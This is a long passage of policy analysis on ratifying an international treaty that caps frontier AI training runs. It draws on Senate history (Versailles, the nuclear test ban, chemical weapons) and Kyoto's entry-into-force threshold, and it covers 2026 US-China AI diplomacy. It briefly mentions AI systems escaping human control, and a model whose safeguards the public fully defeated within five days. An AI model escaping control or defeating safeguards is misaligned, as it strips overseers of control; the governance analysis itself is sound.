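Finke proposes that the agreement first run for five years. During that time, a new organization would draft "relaxation conditions", which would have to be met before the cap could rise. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe damage to society and AI systems that escape human control. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could leave earlier on four months' notice,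 but only because of extraordinary events.

The conditions come later because nobody can write good ones today. The parties could ask a panel of experts whether development was safe, but governments might weigh the risks differently from the panel. They could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. A lack of incidents under a cap would also be weak evidence of what would happen without one. Safety tests can mislead too. Finke describes a system whose safeguards no tester fully defeated in 3,000 hours of testing. When its developer opened the test to the public, several people fully defeated them within five days.

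The closest precedent is the ozone regime, in which governments first agreed to do research and only later to make cuts. Finke reverses part of that order because AI develops much faster. The limits would apply from the start, and only the conditions for lifting them would be left for later.

The proposal leaves open whether legislatures would vote again after five years. If the original treaty authorized the parties to adopt the conditions, a decision by their governments might be enough. If the conditions changed the treaty, many countries would treat them as an amendment and repeat the approval process. An extension could also require another vote. In 2021 the United States extended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with Russia, without another Senate vote, because the text already allowed one extension of up to five years. Russia's parliament did vote on the extension. Drafters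 who want an AI agreement to stay in force past its fifth year should probably include the two-year extension in the text that legislatures first approve.

#### Does an easy exit help?

An easy exit should make some legislators more willing to vote for an agreement. Finke argues that a government will want a plausible way out because its view of AI is likely to change faster than its view of most other subjects. A state with no way out might also cheat instead. This seems right for a country that fears being held back while an outsider catches up.

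But China would also have the right to leave on four months' notice, and American senators who already distrusted Beijing could take that as a reason to vote no. Both sides would have cause to keep chips, engineers and plans ready in case the other left, which would make the agreement less stable.

Finke's reasoning for the four-month notice period makes this worse. It starts from a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to train at the cap and is beginning to build a data center. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data center was finished. This protects the departing state against an outsider but does much less for the remaining parties. If the United States or China left, it would already have data centers and could begin a large run as soon as the notice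 expired. Scher and colleagues deal with that danger by removing the departing state's chips before it leaves, but hardly any government would want to leave on those terms.

A limited first period looks like a better concession to a hesitant legislature than a short notice period, because every party knows the end date in advance. Twelve months' notice within a five-year agreement would give the remaining parties time to react, and legislators could still tell voters that the commitment would end unless governments renewed it. But Finke points out that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend the last year preparing to race, and lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, but it is difficult to imagine the US Senate or the Chinese leadership accepting that.

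### What governments agreed in 2026

Diplomacy has so far produced nothing that needs ratification. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI. At their next summit, in Washington in September, they added a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would begin operating, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would have to tell the other.

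Two governments can set up a channel like this on their own authority. The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline in 1963 with a memorandum that took effect the day they signed it, without a Senate vote. In China, an arrangement to exchange warnings would probably not need the Standing Committee's approval either.

Trump also ruled out anything stronger. He told reporters after the September summit that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", because it leads China by at least a year and intends to keep its lead.

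On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi appealed for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China's government objected to them.

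Other governments have asked for more, but also without binding themselves. The leaders' call of September 2026 is for human control of AI, possibly through a global oversight body. Its backers include Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, while India, the United States and China stayed out, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed it by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The call needs no ratification, but an oversight body with power over companies or data centers almost certainly would. At the UN Security Council, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralized international control of AI.

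The newest proposal is from Britain. On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. "Compact" has no fixed meaning in international law. G20 leaders usually issue political declarations, and a compact in that form could take effect the same day, while a treaty would need domestic approval in each member country. Of the current proposals, Singapore's UN framework convention is the clearest example of one that would need ratification.

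### A political commitment or a treaty?

The main argument for political commitments is speed. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May and an incident channel in September, while the Council of Europe convention is still not in force. No senator, parliament or referendum can block a joint statement, and the two leaders can revise it at their next meeting. Trager recommends a new international body to set AI standards, modeled on those that oversee global finance. Such bodies can often work without a treaty. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, for example, writes banking rules that have no legal force until national regulators adopt them.

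Political commitments don't need a ratification vote at home, but they can still be slow because governments have to agree with each other. The Indian Express reports that UN experts first met to discuss cybersecurity in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms for states. The next group of experts deadlocked.

The main weakness is that nothing binds a successor. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue in November 2023, and their officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. No official round has followed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another. Biden's team had eight months to hold one, so the change of president explains only part of the gap. No rule obliged either government to continue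 the talks, give notice that it was stopping, or explain why.

Treaties don't completely bind later governments either. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. But a treaty adds a notice period, which gives the other parties time to prepare, and usually a duty to give reasons. These are hardly worth two years of ratification for an exchange of safety tests, but they could matter a great deal for a cap on training runs, since a rival that stopped complying without warning might gain a lead the others could never close.

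A cap would also have to bind companies, and a statement by two presidents cannot do that. In 2026 the leaders of six American AI companies signed a White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". The text records what the companies "believe" each of them "should" do but does not compel them to do it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The US government would probably need new legislation to let Chinese inspectors into an American data center, or to take chips from their owners with compensation. Congress could pass it without a treaty, and China could adopt matching rules. That would avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate, but either country could repeal its law without breaking any promise to the other.

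The two forms can follow one another. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state. Secure channels, yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would come next. The two countries would make a binding agreement only after testing ways to verify it. The September channel is one small part of this path.

Diplomats could negotiate most of those early steps in months, and each side would see whether the other keeps small promises before a legislature has to vote on large ones. But steps agreed this way would depend on the people now in office. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a five-year cap that began in 2027 would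 need the cooperation of at least one later American president.

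## The United States Senate: the League of Nations and the nuclear test ban

Trump and Xi could set up an incident channel without a vote in Congress, but a binding cap on training runs would normally have to pass the US Senate, where 34 of the 100 senators can defeat a treaty. The Senate has refused two treaties that mattered to the presidents who signed them, the Treaty of Versailles, which created the League of Nations, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Versailles took effect without the United States, but the test ban never has, partly because its drafters put the United States on a list of countries that must all ratify it first.

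### How the Senate votes on a treaty

Under Article II of the Constitution, the president makes treaties with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, provided two thirds of the senators present agree. The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties. Approval takes 67 votes if all 100 senators take part and 60 if only 90 do.

The president sends the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report it back with or without a recommendation, or take no action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). Unlike a bill, a treaty doesn't lapse when a Congress ends, so it can sit in committee for decades, as the UN Law of the Sea convention has since 1994. If the committee does report a treaty, the majority leader largely decides when it reaches the floor. Senators then vote on a "resolution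 of ratification", which gives the Senate's consent.

Senators can attach conditions to that resolution. Some are addressed to the other parties, as reservations or as interpretive statements called understandings. Others apply only inside the US government, such as a requirement that the president report to Congress each year on whether the other side is complying. Senators can also amend the treaty's text, though the other countries would then have to accept the new wording.

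Each condition needs only a simple majority, but the resolution needs two thirds. If all 100 senators vote, 51 can therefore add a condition that drives away some of the 67 the treaty needs. Senators who oppose the treaty in any form can vote for every damaging condition and then vote against the resolution.

A successful vote allows the president to ratify a treaty, but a president who dislikes the Senate's conditions can decline. After a failed vote, a later Senate can usually try again, because putting a treaty aside permanently takes another two-thirds vote, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senators can also state their terms before negotiators finish a text, as they did in a 1997 resolution on climate.

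### The Treaty of Versailles

President Woodrow Wilson brought the Treaty of Versailles to the Senate in July 1919. The treaty set the terms of peace with Germany and created the League of Nations. In article 10, the League's members promised to protect each other's territory and independence against outside aggression. Republicans held 49 of the 96 Senate seats. Their leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, also chaired the Foreign Relations Committee.

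Around 80 senators would have accepted League membership in some form. Most Democrats supported Wilson's text, and most Republicans wanted reservations of varying strength. The remaining 16 or so, almost all Republicans, opposed any version and became known as the irreconcilables.

Lodge's side attached 14 reservations. The most important released the United States from any duty under article 10 unless Congress agreed in each case. Others let the United States decide which questions were domestic and kept the Monroe Doctrine (the US claim to a special role in the Americas) outside the League's authority. Another let Congress withdraw the country from the League without the president's agreement. Three of the four main allies (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) also had to accept the reservations in writing. The irreconcilables helped pass these terms and then voted against the treaty.

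| Vote | For | Against | Needed | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 1919, with reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 | 4 | 35 |
| November 19, 1919, without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 | 37 | 1 |
| March 19, 1920, with reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 | 21 | 28 |

#### Why Wilson's supporters voted no

The day before the November votes, Wilson, who was recovering from a severe stroke, wrote to Democratic senators asking them to reject Lodge's version, which he called a "nullification" of the treaty. Forty-two of them voted against it, as did 13 irreconcilables.

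Wilson considered article 10 the heart of the League. He thought an aggressor would not fear a promise that depended on a new vote in Congress each time. He expected other governments to respond with reservations of their own. He also thought he could win politically, because senators who had blocked the peace would have to answer to the voters in 1920.

Some of this reasoning was weak even then. Only Congress can declare war under the US Constitution, so the other members could never have been certain of American troops. Britain also seemed willing to accept much of what Lodge wanted. In January 1920, Viscount Grey, who had just been its special envoy in Washington, wrote in *The Times* that American membership with reservations was better than none. The election also went badly, as Warren Harding, a Republican senator who had voted for the reservations, won the presidency in a landslide.

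Before the March vote, senators softened one term so that allies could accept the reservations by not objecting. They also added a fifteenth reservation, supporting Irish self-government. This time 21 Democrats ignored Wilson and voted for the treaty, but 23 followed him and voted against it. If seven of those 23 had switched, the treaty would have passed by 56 to 28.

Even that might not have been enough, since Wilson had made it plain that he didn't want to ratify on Lodge's terms. Historians still dispute whether Lodge's conditions or Wilson's refusal to bargain did more to defeat the treaty. Under the voting rules, each man could block the other's version but lacked the votes to pass his own.

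#### What the other countries did

The Treaty of Versailles took effect on January 10, 1920, more than two months before the Senate's last vote on it, because it needed ratification only by Germany and three of the five principal powers on the winning side. The League began work that month, and the United States never joined.

France lost more from the refusal. To reassure France about a future German attack, Wilson and the British prime minister had each signed a treaty promising to defend it. Britain's promise would take effect only if the United States ratified the American treaty. The Senate never voted on that treaty, so both lapsed. A frontier AI treaty that took effect only if both the United States and China ratified it would carry the same risk.

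The United States was still formally at war with Germany. Congress ended the war with a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house, and Harding signed it in July 1921. The two countries signed a short peace treaty in Berlin in August. It gave the United States most of the rights it would have had under Versailles, including those on reparations, without the duties of League membership. The Senate approved it in October by 66 to 20.

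After the Senate refused the Treaty of Versailles, the United States made a separate peace with Germany that gave it the treaty's benefits without its obligations. These terms were remarkably good for the United States, but Germany had lost the war and could hardly object. If the Senate refused a cap on frontier AI, China would have no reason to offer similar terms.

### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

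The test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. Unlike the allies in 1919, its drafters required every key state to ratify before the treaty could take effect. Under article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having nuclear power or research reactors.

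The list was controversial from the start. Britain, Russia, China and others wanted the ban to also cover India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected to a clause that put pressure on it to join the test ban, and it blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva. Supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly instead, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. India has never signed it, and because India is on the list, the treaty cannot enter into force until India ratifies it.

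By 2025, 178 states had ratified the test ban treaty. Nine of the 44 required states had not: the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. The states that have ratified meet every two years to look for ways to speed up entry into force, but they have no power to waive the list of required states. They can't amend it either, because the treaty's amendment procedure is available only once the treaty is in force. An AI treaty with a list of required states should probably include a way to remove a name before entry into force.

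#### The vote of October 1999

President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, and sent it to the Senate in 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to hold hearings on it. Democrats kept demanding a vote, and at the end of September 1999 the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them one within two weeks. They accepted and soon discovered they were far short of the two thirds they needed.

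Clinton asked for a delay, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one. But the Senate had fixed the schedule by unanimous consent, and a few Republicans refused to change it. The treaty needed 66 votes. On October 13 it failed by 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans voted for it.

Opponents made two main technical objections. The first was that other countries could cheat. A government might muffle the seismic signal of a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and American intelligence officials doubted that they could reliably detect very small Russian tests. The second was that American weapons might become less reliable without explosive testing. The United States had stopped such testing in 1992 and was building a program of computer simulation and laboratory experiments to replace it. The directors of the weapons laboratories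 supported that program but could not yet promise that it would work, and the treaty had no end date.

Partisanship and haste also hurt the treaty. The vote came after only a few days of hearings, and the rules for the debate allowed each party's leader to offer only one amendment, so supporters had little chance to win over doubtful senators by adding conditions. A slower process might have gained some votes, but the treaty needed 18 more to pass.

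#### Answers without a second vote

In January 2001, General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave Clinton a report on how to meet the objections. It recommended spending more on detecting tests and maintaining the weapons. It also proposed that the Senate and the administration review the treaty together every ten years and consider withdrawing if it no longer served American security. None of these steps required other countries to change the treaty's text.

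Later evidence strengthened the case for the treaty. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2012 that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without explosive tests, if it paid for the necessary work, and that detection had improved greatly since 1999. President Barack Obama had promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". But neither he nor anyone since has brought the treaty to a vote, and it is still with the Foreign Relations Committee.

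So better evidence was not enough. A president has to use time and influence to win a treaty vote, and losing a second time would have been worse than not holding a vote. Some opponents also objected to giving up testing at all, and better seismometers could not change their minds. The same could happen with a cap on frontier AI. Better verification would address the concerns of senators who worry about Chinese cheating, but not of those who think the United States should keep its lead.

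Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In November 2023, President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing that ratification, on the grounds that Russia should have the same status as the United States. Russia remains a signatory and said that it would not test unless the United States did. The withdrawal hardly changed the treaty's legal position, since eight of the 44 required states had already failed to ratify it. But it showed that a treaty can lose existing ratifications while its members wait for a holdout.

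#### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The network for detecting tests has operated for years anyway. In November 1996, the signatories passed a resolution that set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build the network. Because the commission was founded by this resolution, it did not have to wait for the 44 ratifications. The signatories pay for it. More than 300 of the 337 planned facilities are now ready. They detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

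The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton, and the network was only a little over half finished, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon that matched it.

However, the treaty's on-site inspections are not yet available because they can begin only after it enters into force. In February 2026, a State Department official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020 and trying to muffle it. The commission replied that its network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have requested an inspection of the site.

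Governments that signed an AI treaty could likewise set up a technical body before the treaty took effect. It could agree on how to count compute, test monitoring equipment and run a voluntary register of data centers. But the Vienna network works largely because an explosion sends signals across borders. Outsiders can detect much less from a training run, so an AI inspectorate would depend far more on access inside other countries. In the test-ban system, that access still depends on further ratifications.

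### Chemical weapons: 74 votes and 28 conditions

On April 24, 1997, two years before the test-ban vote, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. Republicans controlled the Senate then too, and Helms already chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The treaty bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants, including private ones. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it.

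The Chemical Weapons Convention had some advantages. Republican presidents had negotiated and signed it, Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons, and the main chemical industry association supported it. Senators also faced a deadline. Enough other states had ratified the convention for it to take effect on April 29 whatever the Senate did, and if the United States joined late, it risked losing its say in how the new inspectorate would work. Senators faced no such deadline on the test-ban treaty, because it couldn't take effect without US ratification.

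Clinton's officials also had time to bargain, because they had called off a vote in September 1996 when it looked likely to fail. In the following months they worked out 28 conditions with Helms and other senators, and Clinton agreed to a reorganization of the State Department that Helms had long wanted.

Many of the conditions dealt with reports, costs and the rights of American companies. For example, if a plant's owner refused entry, inspectors would need a search warrant. Another condition barred samples taken in the United States from leaving the country for analysis. Critics considered it harmful because other governments could copy it and keep suspicious samples at home. The convention bans reservations to its articles, so the Senate mostly wrote instructions to the president instead.

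Opponents wanted five more conditions. One would have delayed American ratification until Russia ratified, and another until a group of countries including China, Iran and North Korea had done so. Either could have kept the United States out of the treaty for years. The Senate removed all five by majority vote, which shows that the simple-majority rule can protect a treaty as well as wreck it.

After the vote, Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that allowed inspections of private plants, and inspections of American industry began only in 2000. A law to let inspectors into data centers could stall in the House in the same way, even after 67 senators had approved a frontier AI treaty.

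### Ways around the two-thirds rule

Most American international agreements never go to the Senate as treaties. A president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement in an ordinary law, or can conclude one alone. Either kind can bind the United States under international law as fully as a treaty.

#### An agreement approved by both houses

Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993. The Senate vote was 61 to 38, five votes short of the two-thirds a treaty would have needed. President Richard Nixon had used the same route for arms control in 1972, when he submitted the first agreement limiting American and Soviet missile launchers to both houses and Congress approved it by joint resolution.

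The Constitution does not mention the method, and legal scholars disagree about whether it can replace a treaty on every subject. When opponents challenged the free trade agreement, a federal appeals court declined to rule in 2001 because it considered the issue a political question. When the Senate consented to several arms control treaties, including New START in 2010, it declared that it would consider agreements that significantly limit American armaments only as treaties. That declaration doesn't bind later senators, but many would defend the Senate's power.

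Passing a bill takes fewer Senate votes than approving a treaty, but it is still hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster (a delaying tactic), as well as a majority in the House and the president's signature. If the president vetoes a bill, supporters need two thirds of both houses to override the veto, which is harder than approving a treaty.

#### An agreement made by the president alone

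An executive agreement needs no new vote, but it must rest on the president's own constitutional powers or on authority that Congress or an earlier treaty has already given. Presidents have used such agreements to settle claims with foreign governments, and in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld one with Iran that ended the hostage crisis. Presidents have also joined the Paris climate agreement twice without a Senate vote.

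Two limits would matter for AI. First, a president cannot use an executive agreement to override a law, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that a president could not alone turn an international obligation into domestic law that binds state courts. So a president could promise China a cap but, as with a joint statement, could not enforce it against companies without legislation. Second, a 1961 arms control law requires a treaty or further legislation for any commitment to reduce or limit American armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". This law might not apply to a cap on civilian models, but it probably would apply to one that covered the Pentagon's models.

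Many in Congress already think presidents use this power too freely. AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill with 23 Republican cosponsors that would require the Senate's consent before the United States joined or rejoined any international climate agreement. In *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Nixon (2026) criticizes agreements that presidents make without telling legislators. A cap on AI made by executive agreement would very likely draw the same complaints.

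### The Senate elected in November 2026

From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44. The 56 include two senators who caucus with the Democrats (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the election and won at least 259 of the 435 House seats (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026).

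If all 100 senators voted and every Democrat supported a treaty, it would need 11 Republicans. Each Democrat who voted no would raise that number by one. A treaty supported by all 44 Republicans would need 23 Democrats. Absences reduce the number of votes required. If six Republicans stayed away, 63 votes would be enough, so a treaty that all the Democrats supported would need only seven Republicans.

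Winning eleven Republican votes is possible. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START under Obama and 29 for the chemical weapons treaty under Clinton, but only four voted for the test-ban treaty. For an agreement approved by both houses, Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, plus the president's signature. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if they finish with 259 seats in the House, 31 Republican representatives.

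Senators can't start this process, because only the president can submit a treaty. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams reported. Unless he changes his mind, the Senate elected in 2026 may never vote on a cap. A new Senate, with a third of its seats newly filled, will have convened by the time the next president takes office.

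If Trump changed his mind, a treaty could have a much better chance in the Senate. A Republican president who asked for a treaty with China would win votes from Republicans who would reject the same text from a Democrat. The Senate approved President Ronald Reagan's treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988.

#### What senators have asked for

Seventeen Democratic senators made the clearest request for an agreement in a letter to Trump the day before the September summit with Xi. They asked for a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models, with technical means to verify that each side complies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual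 pause in development and compared the task to nuclear talks with the Soviet Union. The letter didn't specify whether the agreement should be a treaty, which would need 67 votes in the Senate; the signatories make up about a quarter of that number.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has gone further and called for a comprehensive AI treaty with China, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). He also introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department set safety rules. That threshold is ten times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but the bill would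 bind the United States whatever China did. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Chuck Schumer, the next majority leader, has pressed Trump to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment away from China. On December 1 he beat Chris Van Hollen, who had led the letter of the 17, by 38 votes to 12, according to The New Republic's *Schumer Wins Senate Leader Despite Voters Demanding Change*. The contest was about the party's general direction, so it is poor evidence of what Democrats think about an AI treaty. But Schumer will control the Senate's schedule, and he has said more about chip exports than about shared limits.

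The two positions are compatible in principle. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico signed both the letter of the 17 and an earlier letter, published by Senate Democrats, against bargaining away AI chips. But the positions could conflict in a negotiation, because Beijing might ask for access to chips in exchange for a cap. Senators of both parties would resist that. In 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that would have required companies to offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025).

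Republicans are divided about the danger, but few have asked for an agreement with China. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, hopes the two parties can find common ground on "catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, though he was talking about domestic legislation.

In a letter published in May, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana accepts that nobody yet knows whether people can keep very powerful AI under control (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). But he rejects agreements modeled on arms control, because he expects China to cheat and thinks AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He also wants the United States to be first to build systems that can improve AI better than humans can.

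Banks would still talk to China about some measures. His test for choosing them is that the United States should want the policy for its own security even if it knew that China might cheat. Stronger protection against model theft would pass, as would requiring companies to report serious incidents to the government. A cap on training runs would fail for anyone who thinks that China would take the lead if the United States paused alone. To win over a senator with this view, a president would have to show either that China could not cheat for long without being caught, or that the capped training runs were too dangerous for the United States to attempt even if China went ahead.

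## The Kyoto Protocol: a threshold set by share of emissions

The Senate also opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which industrialized countries promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, because it worried about binding the United States while China stayed free. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it still took effect in February 2005 because its drafters had set a threshold that the other industrialized countries could narrowly reach. They needed Russia to reach it, and Russia was slow to ratify.

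The protocol is a treaty under the 1992 UN climate convention. The industrialized countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, each with its own target. The United States was to cut by 7 percent, the European Union by 8, and Japan and Canada by 6, while Russia only had to not exceed its 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, accepted no new limits.

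### How the negotiators arrived at 55 percent

Under Article 25, the Kyoto Protocol takes effect on the ninetieth day after at least 55 parties to the climate convention have ratified it. Those parties must include industrialized countries that together produced at least 55 percent of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (UNFCCC, 1997).

Governments had wanted very different rules. The small island states proposed 30 ratifications and Switzerland 20, with no condition on emissions. Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to wait until every industrialized country had ratified. Norway suggested combining a number of states with a share of emissions, and most delegations came to support that idea but disagreed about the share. Japan and Canada asked for 75 percent, and the developing countries wanted no more than 50.

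The chairman of the talks, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela of Argentina, insisted on a footnote warning ministers that a 75 percent threshold would give one party a veto. The footnote did not name the United States, which had 36.1 percent of the emissions. Estrada tried 60 percent, then lowered it to 55. In the final session Canada asked for 65 and Japan for 60, but he ruled that there was no consensus to change his figure.

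The negotiators also fixed the data in advance by attaching a table of 1990 emissions for the 34 industrialized countries that had filed their national reports in time. This meant nobody could later dispute whether the ratifications had passed the threshold, as could have happened with the Montreal Protocol, which left "estimated global consumption" undefined. But the table made the threshold somewhat arbitrary. Ukraine, a large emitter, had not filed its report, so its ratification could count toward the 55 parties but not toward the 55 percent. Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 as its economy shrank, yet its share was still based on its Soviet-era emissions.

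### The American refusal

The US Senate set out its conditions for a climate agreement more than four months before the Kyoto conference ended. On July 25, 1997, it voted 95 to 0, with five senators absent, to adopt a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The resolution advised against signing any climate agreement that limited industrialized countries' emissions unless it also set specific limits for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

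The resolution was not binding, and the debate in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows that senators disagreed a good deal despite their unanimous vote. Hagel doubted that global warming was a problem at all. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought the danger was clear but voted for the resolution. Kerry said that nothing in it contradicted the talks' mandate, which exempted developing countries from new commitments. He corrected himself after Byrd replied that it plainly did, and that a promise by those countries to negotiate later would not be enough.

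American diplomats therefore went to Kyoto with terms that the other governments had ruled out two years earlier. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four Republican senators that he opposed it because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy. The resolution had raised both objections, and Bush's letter cited the vote. Later that month his administration said it had no interest in carrying out the protocol.

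### Who could still block it

At the start, Kyoto could enter into force without states responsible for 45 percent of the emissions, so no single state had a veto. But each refusal reduces that margin. If the threshold is *T* percent and states with a combined share of *R* percent have already refused, any other state with more than 100 − *T* − *R* percent can block the treaty.

Without the United States, 63.9 percent of the emissions remained, and the margin above the 55 percent threshold shrank from 45 percentage points to 8.9. Russia, with 17.4 percent, could now block the protocol alone, because its refusal would have left only 46.5 percent. Japan, with 8.5 percent, could not quite do so, since 55.3 percent would have remained without it. If Australia (2.1 percent) had refused as well, the total would have dropped to 53.2 percent. By the official table, a joint refusal by Japan and Austria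 (0.4 percent) would also have blocked the protocol, while one by Japan and Switzerland (0.3 percent) would have left just enough for it to enter into force.

The choice of 55 percent made a great difference, as the same figures show for the other thresholds that governments proposed.

| Threshold | Margin left after the US refusal | States that could then block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.9% | Russia |
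| 55% (adopted) | 8.9% | Russia |
| 60% | 3.9% | Russia, Japan, Germany, United Kingdom |
| 65% | None | The US refusal would already have blocked it |
| 75% | None | The US refusal would already have blocked it |

The 65 percent threshold that Canada requested late would thus have let Bush end the protocol on his own in 2001, and the 60 percent threshold that Japan sought would have given Japan a veto.

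### What the holdouts gained in 2001

The protocol left many of its rules undecided, including how much credit countries would get for carbon absorbed by their forests. A country with more credit could emit more and still meet its target. According to Boisson de Chazournes's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, many of the 84 signatories did not want to ratify until they knew these rules. Talks on the rules collapsed in The Hague in November 2000, largely because the European Union would not accept the large forest credits that the United States, Japan and Canada wanted.

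Eight months later, in Bonn, it accepted them for Japan and Canada. Boisson de Chazournes recounts that the American withdrawal had made the protocol's supporters more determined to save it. It had also made them depend on countries they could previously have done without. Japan was allowed credit for up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, and Canada up to 12 million. Japan's credit was worth about 4 percent of its 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, or roughly two thirds of the cut it had promised. Germany, whose emissions were nearly as large, was allowed 1.24 million tonnes. Japan has more than twice as much forest as Germany, but that hardly explains a credit ten times as large. The negotiators had started with a formula that discounted forest growth by 85 percent, then adjusted the results for "national circumstances", including how hard each country would find it to meet its target.

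Russia's share at Bonn was 17.63 million tonnes, and its government asked for more. At the next conference, in Marrakesh, a draft decision dated November 9 in UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) offered 25 million, with a footnote describing the change as the correction of an error. The conference finally decided on 33 million, according to a note to UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001).

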